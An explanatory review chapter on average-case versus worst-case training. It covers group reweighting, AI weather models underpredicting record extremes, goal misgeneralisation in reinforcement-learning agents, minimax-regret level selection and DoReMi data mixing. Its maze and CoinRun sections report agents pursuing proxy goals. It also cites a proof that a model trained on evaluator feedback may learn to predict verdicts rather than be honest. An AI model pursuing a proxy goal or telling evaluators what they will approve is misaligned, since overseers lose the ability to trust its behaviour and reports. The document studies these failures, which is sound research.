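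Pan and colleagues then used the model to calculate which change in the mix would raise average group accuracy fastest. This often differs from moving straight towards equal groups. They tested the calculated change on versions of four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, starting from mixes where the model predicted a large difference between the two approaches. It improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance for the same number of added or removed examples. These starting points favour the method, since the two approaches are similar for many other mixes.

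They also trained networks on 343 mixes of each dataset and found that some unequal mixes matched the balanced one and some beat it. The matches are consistent with the model, but the better results are not, because in the model, training on equal groups gives the best possible classifier for a test on equal groups. With hundreds of mixes to compare, a few may beat the balanced one by chance.

One of the paper's practical tests has a clearer problem. It starts from a version of Waterbirds with unequal groups and repeats images until the groups reach a target mix. Equal groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, and the calculated mix gave 54.1%. For discarding images until the groups are equal, the paper lists a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% and an average over groups of 77.7%. At least one of these last two figures must be wrong, because the worst group's accuracy can't be higher than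 the average.

Planning a mix in this way requires group labels and estimates of how easily the network can recognise the bird and the background. The calculation maximises the average over groups. This also helped the worst group in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but they have no general proof that it will. The model assumes unlimited data from every group. In a collection of 1,000 images, a group with a 5% share has only 50, so the network may fail on it for lack of examples even when the background is no longer a useful clue.

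## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

A heatwave hotter than any on record has no earlier example, so weather forecasters can't collect more examples of some of the events that matter most to them, the way someone could take more photographs of waterbirds on land.

### Learning from reconstructed weather

Most forecasts used to come from physics-based models, which start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. A leading one is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI models such as Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast learn from examples of how the weather changed in the past and don't contain these equations.

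The training examples come from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. Most of these models use ERA5, which is produced by ECMWF. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) explains that a physics-based model first produces a short forecast, which a correction procedure then blends with 12 hours of observations. Models of this kind predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, typically six, from its current state, then repeat the step on their own output to forecast days ahead. GraphCast was trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 to minimise the mean squared difference between its predictions and ERA5.

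In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Fuxi, with HRES over land in 2020. All three had lower average errors than HRES for wind at nearly all *lead times* (how far ahead a forecast is made). GraphCast and Fuxi also had lower average errors for temperature at most lead times. Ordinary weather makes up most of both the training data and the test year, and training minimises almost the same score that the test uses. The networks can also fit local conditions near the ground, where physics-based models rely on fixed approximations.

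### What squared error rewards

Suppose a town has a 90% chance of 20 m/s winds and a 10% chance of 60 m/s. The expected squared error of a forecast $f$ is

$$\mathbb E[(y-f)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + (\mathbb E[y]-f)^2$$

so the best single number is the mean, 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 m/s. Its expected squared error is 144, compared with 160 for a forecast of 20 m/s and 1,440 for a forecast of 60 m/s. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast a wind speed that never occurs.

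Uncertainty about a storm's position has the same effect on a whole map. Suppose a storm will certainly bring 60 m/s winds to one of ten towns and leave the other nine with 20 m/s, but nobody can tell which town it will hit. Each town then has the odds in the example, so the best forecast is 24 m/s for all ten, and the map shows no storm even though one is certain to come.

For a storm whose drop in pressure has a bell shape of depth $D$ and width $s$, with position errors that follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$ in each direction, the mean forecast shows a drop of only

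$$D \cdot \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

If $s$ is 100 km, a position error of 50 km leaves 80% of the depth, and an error of 200 km leaves 20%. Forecasts further ahead have larger position errors, so they are blurrier.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on record-breaking weather. For each grid cell and calendar month, they defined a record as any value beyond the ERA5 extremes for 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting every affected cell and time.

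On these cases, HRES had lower errors than all three AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and smaller beyond five days. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it only mildly underestimated extreme heat and wind. The AI models also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

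Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. An AI model trained on squared error estimates the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome and can therefore produce extreme values. In their view, the muted AI forecasts result from the training loss and do not necessarily indicate a weakness of the models.

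This explains why the AI models forecast too few records. In the wind example, a mean forecast never reaches 60 m/s, while a single simulation drawn from the correct probabilities reaches it 10% of the time. Squared error can also produce the linear pattern. If temperatures follow a bell curve and 10% of their variance is unpredictable, even the best mean forecast is on average 1°C too low on days that turn out 10°C above normal, and 2°C too low on days 20°C above normal.

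But squared error alone can't explain why HRES was more accurate on the records. When the wind reaches 60 m/s, the mean forecast of 24 m/s has a squared error of 1,296. A single simulation forecasts 20 m/s nine times out of ten and 60 m/s once, so its mean squared error is 1,440. With the same information, the mean forecast has a smaller error even on extreme days. The AI models must therefore have had less information about the record days than HRES, or have fallen short of the best mean forecast, unless HRES gained by forecasting extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues found little sign that it did, since HRES forecast about as many records as occurred, with a slight excess for heat at short lead times.

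The choice of reference data could also have favoured HRES, because the main comparison scored it against ECMWF's own operational analysis and the AI models against ERA5. HRES still did better than the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when Zhang and colleagues scored all three against the same analysis.

### Removing the strong storms from the data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the training data on the AI model FourCastNet by changing nothing else. They trained five networks from scratch on each of five versions of ERA5 for 1979 to 2015, then tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

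The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. Category 5 storms reach pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5. To remove storms of Categories 3 to 5, the researchers deleted every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which amounted to a quarter of the data. As a control, they deleted the same number of snapshots at random but kept all the strong storms.

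| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All of ERA5 | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed in the western Pacific only | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

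Networks trained without strong storms forecast moderate cyclones in place of devastating ones. When the researchers started a forecast with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. In the control, removing a quarter of the data at random did no harm, which shows that the missing storms caused these errors.

The networks' training data included pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well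 as the one trained on all the data. Coverage thus depends on whether the data contain a similar physical process, even in another region.

Average scores did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong storms were as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. They could still predict these paths because large-scale winds, which are not rare, steer cyclones.

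Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, which takes less computation to train than newer models, but they expect the result to apply to other models that learn in the same way. Their networks trained on the full dataset still somewhat underestimated the strength of storms, so missing data isn't the only problem.

### Forecasting a distribution

Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. One way to train them is with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the observed value $y$:

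$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb E|X-y| - \tfrac12\, \mathbb E|X-X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalises draws far from the observation, and the second rewards spread, so a network does not gain by making all its forecasts the same. Lower scores are better. In the wind example, forecasting the true odds has an expected score of 3.6. Forecasting 20 m/s with certainty, which ignores the storm, scores 4.0, and forecasting 24 m/s with certainty, which was best under squared error, scores 7.2.

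Google DeepMind's FGN, also called WeatherNext 2, uses this loss. GenCast, another DeepMind model, is a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into a plausible weather map. With either method, each ensemble member can show a full-strength storm in a different place.

Wessel and colleagues compared operational versions of both with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in forecasting 2022 land temperatures, using ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. They also tested the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared error of the forecast probability that a record will occur.

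| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member | Records observed per record forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The AI ensembles missed far fewer records than the raw physics ensemble, and their probabilities were more reliable than those of either physics version. Part of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. HRES had a much lower error on records than the average of the physics ensemble, so beating the ensemble does not show that an AI model would beat HRES. It is also uncertain which events were records. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI advantage was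 inconsistent when forecasts were checked against ERA5. When they were checked against 5,778 weather stations, FGN improved the Brier score for records by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days.

These results don't show that probabilistic training helps beyond the range of the data. A record-high temperature for one grid cell in May can be normal for that cell in July or for a cell further south, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a network can learn from similar events elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation. CRPS changes which forecast scores best on a given training example, but it doesn't add examples of storms that are missing from the data.

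Cyclone forecasts give some evidence that the training data still matter after the loss has changed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested GenCast and FGN on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. But both AI models underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of those in ECMWF's operational analysis.

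This weakness probably comes from training on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. Both AI models were later trained on the operational analysis, where storms are stronger, yet their winds and pressures remained close to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove that the earlier training caused the weakness. Blurring over uncertain positions can't explain it, because they measured the peak wind in each member before averaging.

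### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

Google DeepMind began issuing cyclone forecasts from an AI model in June 2025. The model had learned from global weather data and 45 years of tropical cyclone records, according to *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (Local 10, 2025). In preliminary figures from *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025), its five-day forecasts of storm position in the Atlantic were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, analyzed that season's forecasts and ranked the model first for both track and intensity, according to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025).

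The intensity forecasts from DeepMind's model are the most striking result, because earlier AI models predicted intensity poorly. ECMWF's own AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based model in 2025 but showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), Kate Musgrave, a Colorado State University researcher who evaluates such models, attributes DeepMind's success to the added data on how past hurricanes developed. Her explanation would fit the removal experiment, but the two models also differ in other ways.

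The best-known success was Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 185 mph. While Melissa was still an 80-mph Category 1 storm, the National Hurricane Center predicted that it would reach Category 5, largely because of DeepMind's forecasts, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Melissa was extreme but not unprecedented. Its central pressure fell to 892 millibars, while Hurricane Patricia's had fallen to 872 in the eastern Pacific in 2015. The model may therefore have learned from strong storms in other oceans, so the forecast does not show that it can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data.

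*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific in 2026 up to 6 September, and beat the Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In October, physics-based models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Evidence from the Atlantic is limited because Isaias was its only hurricane that year, but the Pacific had a record season.

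These rankings are averages over a season, so they give little evidence of how the models perform on the rarest storms. The Hurricane Center still combines AI and physics-based models. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. Stopping the physics-based models would also remove the source of the AI models' training data, because the reanalyses they train on require a physics-based model to produce.

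### Adding simulated extremes

Reweighting can't make up for storms that are missing from the training data, but adding simulated storms might, as Sun et al. and Zhang et al. both suggest. Zhang et al. cite the removal experiment as a sign that this works. However, the storms that helped in that experiment came from ERA5, so it shows that including such storms in the training data helps, but doesn't test whether simulated ones would.

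Researchers can simulate extreme storms by running a physics-based model and repeatedly selecting the runs that are heading towards an extreme. They can also alter a simulation of a real storm. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, did this with a weather model that let them calculate how each change to the starting conditions would affect the outcome. They adjusted those conditions in small steps until the forecast storm behaved as they wanted. In the simulation, Hurricane Fiona, which had travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar solutions for four other hurricanes.

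Simulated storms added to training data are only as realistic as the model that produces them. If that model is a neural network trained without storms of that strength, its errors would pass into the new training data. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based simulations more promising because generative AI models have not yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their training data. Even physically sound storms would need realistic weather around them, and nobody yet knows how best to insert them into global weather snapshots.

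## A maze agent that learns the wrong goal

Researchers can add rare situations to training data more easily for computer games than for weather forecasts, because a program can generate as many game levels of any kind as they want. But an agent trained on 100,000 different levels can still fail when one object is moved.

In *reinforcement learning*, an *agent* observes its environment, takes actions and sometimes receives a reward. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise its *return*, which is the total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards counted slightly less. The standard objective is the expected return over the training levels, so this is average-case training that maximizes reward instead of minimizing loss.

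### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin, which is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The obstacles varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent stays capable in new situations but behaves as if it had a different goal (a *proxy goal*) that coincided with the intended one in training. Langosco and colleagues argue that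 such failures can be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because the agent applies its skills to the wrong goal.

The reward was correct throughout, but in every training level the agent earned the same reward for running right as for collecting the coin, so nothing in training favoured either behaviour. The COVID-19 detectors had the same problem when the markers on a scan matched the diagnosis.

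To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it followed a fixed rule without any goal. In a small grid, this method correctly classified a path to the goal's old position as goal-directed and a mostly random walk as not. The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour.

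The share of coins collected can also be misleading, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. According to the study, it is plausible that the difference came only from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often, and larger shares helped further. Later work describes 2% as enough to prevent the failure, but the original paper claims only that it "greatly improved" generalisation. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze, with a piece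 of cheese placed at random within a region around one corner, but it kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

### Which proxy an agent learns

If several goals fit the training levels, the network and the training method determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another test, they made the wall at the end of CoinRun levels permeable. Their training method uses one network to choose actions and another to predict future reward, and the two networks had learned different proxies. The predicted reward was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

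Brown and Young (2026) studied these preferences more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, most of them on one object first and then on another. They then let each agent choose between the objects in 276 different pairs. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the preferences were fairly consistent even though training had not required this. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a preference from the first stage of training often survived the second.

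Not every agent has one clear proxy, though. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, and that their choice among them was often inexplicable.

### Levels that separate the two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines which training objectives rule out this failure. Its main example is a simulated mouse that gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

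A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than $C$ below the best attainable. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because a mouse can reach the corner and stay there without finding the cheese.

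Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. The danger arises when $\alpha$ is tiny and $\beta$ is large. Distinguishing levels correspond to the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset.

Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so the theorems allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They assume returns between 0 and 1. $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on a distribution $\Lambda$ of levels.

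**Theorem 1.** If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy $\pi$ is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner, and the cheese is there in 99% of training mazes. The mouse gets the full reward in those mazes, so, ignoring the small discount for time, its average return is at least 0.99 out of a possible 1. A training procedure that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 can stop with this policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in every deployment maze, the same mouse may get no reward.

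The second theorem uses regret instead of expected return. Regret here is the gap between a policy's return in a level and the best return attainable in that level. *Minimax regret* training aims to find the policy whose highest regret across all levels is lowest.

**Theorem 2.** If the highest regret of $\pi$ in any level is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value that any policy can achieve, then for every distribution $\Lambda$ over the same levels

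$$V(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon$$

The proof relies on the mouse seeing the whole maze. One policy can then take the shortest path to the cheese in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze, and therefore on average over any mix of mazes. The mouse that runs to the corner does not meet this condition, however rare the other mazes are, because one solvable maze in which it misses the cheese gives it a regret of nearly 1. Conversely, any policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every possible mix must meet the condition.

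The comparison is somewhat unequal, because keeping regret within $\varepsilon$ on the worst level is much harder than keeping it within $\varepsilon$ on average. If a policy's average regret in training is at most $\varepsilon$, its average regret on the distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1\%$, average-case training could also guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01 on those levels, but only if it got within 0.0001 of the optimum. Theorem 2 doesn't provide a way to find a policy with low regret on every level, so its practical use depends on whether anyone can train one.

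The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the mouse has time to check only one side. It can do no better than guess, so its regret is about 0.5 in each. Minimax regret then permits a regret of up to 0.5 in every other maze, even those the mouse could solve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent reaches this bound on all levels, the training procedure selects only levels where regret can't fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective along the lines of Beukman's work could solve this.

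### Selecting levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three environments, each a grid of 13 by 13 squares with randomly placed walls.

| Environment | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
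| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The average-case method was domain randomisation, as in the control experiments. Here it drew every training level from a fixed mix containing a share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels.

The regret-based methods add an *adversary*, a procedure that selects training levels on which the agent's regret is high. The simpler one, *robust prioritised level replay* (PLR), keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. At each step it does one of two things:

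1. It draws new levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret on them without training, and keeps those with the highest regret.
2. It trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their estimated regret.

A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It keeps the edited copies with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese, so they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't create the first one.

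Both methods require the best attainable return in a level. The researchers tried two ways of finding it. One calculates it exactly with a search algorithm written for each environment. The other uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level, which requires no knowledge of the game but may be too low.

To avoid goal misgeneralisation, domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels but scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with smaller shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

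The number of examples does not explain the difference. If each training batch held one level for each of the 256 parallel copies of the game, domain randomisation in Cheese in the Corner went through about 1.6 million levels. With the cheese placed at random in 1% of them, the mouse trained on roughly 16,000 such levels and still learned to go to the corner. The data covered the situation, but the average-case objective gave it too little weight. At 0.001%, ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 such levels and produced more by editing them.

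Longer training only partly made up for not selecting levels by regret. The researchers extended domain randomisation on Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. It gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares it was still less robust than most regret-based methods were after 200 million steps. The regret-based methods took about 80 minutes per run in the cheese environments, compared with 40 for domain randomisation, because they also have to play some levels only to estimate regret.

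The exact thresholds depend on the experimental setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the network received six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, every method, including domain randomisation, was fairly robust even at low shares. When the researchers tested one agent per setting on 122 cheese positions in a single maze, some agents did badly at certain positions despite finding the cheese at others.

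### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the highest return the agent had ever achieved. To see how this can happen, suppose a mouse always runs to the corner and has never found the cheese in some maze. Its highest and latest returns there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0. The adversary therefore discards the level, even though the true regret is nearly 1 and the mouse needs to train on this level most.

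In a simple maze, a mouse that is still exploring will sometimes find the cheese by chance, which corrects the estimate. This is less likely in Keys and Chests, because a high return requires a good sequence of keys and chests, and the distinguishing levels have few chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the biased estimates skewed ACCEL's choice of levels even more than PLR's, because ACCEL has more freedom to change its levels. The exact calculation avoided the problem but had to compare 21,600 sequences of keys and chests per level, and such a calculation would be impossible for most real tasks.

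This complicates one of their hopes, that the method will improve as AI systems become more capable because a more capable adversary will be better at finding rare, high-regret situations. An adversary that searches more widely needs accurate estimates, or it will find levels where they are wrong.

Other ways of estimating regret also have weaknesses. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, describe PAIRED, which trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' returns. If both learn the same proxy, the difference is small. FARR finds the best return for each level by training a separate policy on it, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation and limits how many levels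 a developer can check. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls wrong estimates a fundamental challenge. They can make the adversary overlook informative levels or concentrate on levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

Recent proposals try to improve the estimates. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting how the environment will change, and proves that this reduces the worst-case error of a common estimate if the term is weighted correctly. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Their own estimate did better, especially in large environments. They aimed to improve generalisation as a whole, so it is unclear how much their estimate would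 help when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal.

### Why the adversary should not minimise return

An adversary that chooses the levels where the agent's return is lowest doesn't need to estimate the best attainable return, but, as Jackson and colleagues explain, it has an incentive to generate impossible levels. Some randomly generated mazes, for example, have walls all round the cheese. Every policy gets a return of 0 there, so every policy has the same worst-case return, and the objective doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. Regret in these mazes is also 0, because no policy could do better, so a regret-based adversary has no incentive to choose them.

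Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried this. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes in the buffer were impossible at most values of $\alpha$, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The agents did badly even with the cheese in the corner, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from. Pfohl and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with older hospital patients.

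### What the designer still has to supply

Regret-based training needs no list of proxy goals and, unlike group DRO, no group labels, but distinguishing levels must be available in training. With $\alpha = 0$, PLR never encounters one, and neither does ACCEL if its edits can't move the cheese. When the researchers let the edits place the cheese anywhere, ACCEL succeeded even at $\alpha = 0$. However, to program that edit, a designer had to recognize that the cheese's position could vary, and a designer who recognized that could also place the cheese randomly from the start.

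The distinguishing levels don't have to cover every cheese position. In another experiment, they had the cheese only within a small region around the corner, and the researchers tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation failed for every region size, while the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded.

If nobody can produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one before deployment, the agent needs some other protection. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) explores letting an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent must recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, which could be hard when only the position of one object has changed.

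The reward must also be correct in the levels that distinguish the two goals. Suppose a designer who has only seen cheese in the corner writes a reward for reaching the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese then has no regret in any level, and minimax regret training will reliably produce it. Getting the reward right is easy in a game, where the program can compute it from the cheese's position, but much harder when people judge the agent's work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of being honest, even if every verdict in training is correct. The two goals lead to different behaviour only where the evaluator makes mistakes, and in those cases the reward favours predicting the verdict.

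As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and all three of their environments are small grids that the agent can see in full. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object more generally that measuring agents against the best possible result can't separate disappointing outcomes from harmful ones. They propose comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. If the best attainable return is 1, an agent with a regret of 0.5 gets a return of 0.5, which is an improvement if doing nothing would yield 0 but harmful if doing nothing would yield 0.9. A policy that satisfies Theorem 2 with a small $\varepsilon$ largely avoids this problem, provided that doing nothing was one of its options, because its return can't be more than $\varepsilon$ below the return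 from doing nothing. The Keys and Chests agents that trained on biased estimates had no such guarantee.

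## Language models: data mixtures, disagreeing raters and safety training

A program could calculate the reward for the mouse in the maze, but language models serve many purposes and people, so their developers have to decide which texts and whose judgements the models learn from. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. In *preference training*, it learns to give replies that people rate highly. Safety training, which overlaps with preference training, teaches it to avoid harmful replies and actions. All three kinds of training normally optimise an average.

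### Setting the share of each source

Pretraining datasets combine text from different sources, or *domains*, such as web pages, books, code and research papers. The Pile, a public dataset of 800 gigabytes, has 22 domains, and its creators chose each domain's share by rules of thumb. Other developers have tuned the shares to raise scores on particular tests. This can require training thousands of models, and the resulting mixture may suit only those tests.

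Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used worst-case training to set the shares without looking at any test. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small *reference model* on the default shares.
2. Train a *proxy model* of the same size with group DRO, treating each domain as a group, and average the domain weights over the whole run.
3. Build a new training set in which those averages are the domains' shares, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

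In the main experiment, the two small models had 280 million parameters each and the large one had 8 billion. Training both small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

The proxy model solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_\alpha \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \left[ L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}} \right]$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$, $L_i(\theta)$ is the proxy's mean loss per token there, and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. The difference in brackets is the *excess loss*.

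Raw loss would be a poor guide because some text stays harder to predict than other text however much of it a model has read. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.0 on chat logs and 1.5 on legal documents, while the reference model has 2.9 and 1.2. Weighting by raw loss would put all the weight on the chat logs. The excess loss is only 0.1 there and 0.3 on the legal documents, so weighting by excess loss would put all the weight on the legal documents, where the proxy has more room to improve. When Xie and colleagues used only the proxy's loss, or only the reference model's, the large model's accuracy improved less than when they used the difference.

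Excess loss resembles Agarwal and Zhang's regret criterion, but uses the reference model's loss in place of the lowest attainable loss. If the reference model was trained on too little legal text, its loss on that text will be well above the lowest attainable, and the proxy model can match it without much legal text either. Xie and colleagues partly address this by repeating the procedure with a reference model trained on the new shares.

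On The Pile, the method more than quintupled the share of general web text:

| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| GitHub code | 4.3% | 1.8% |
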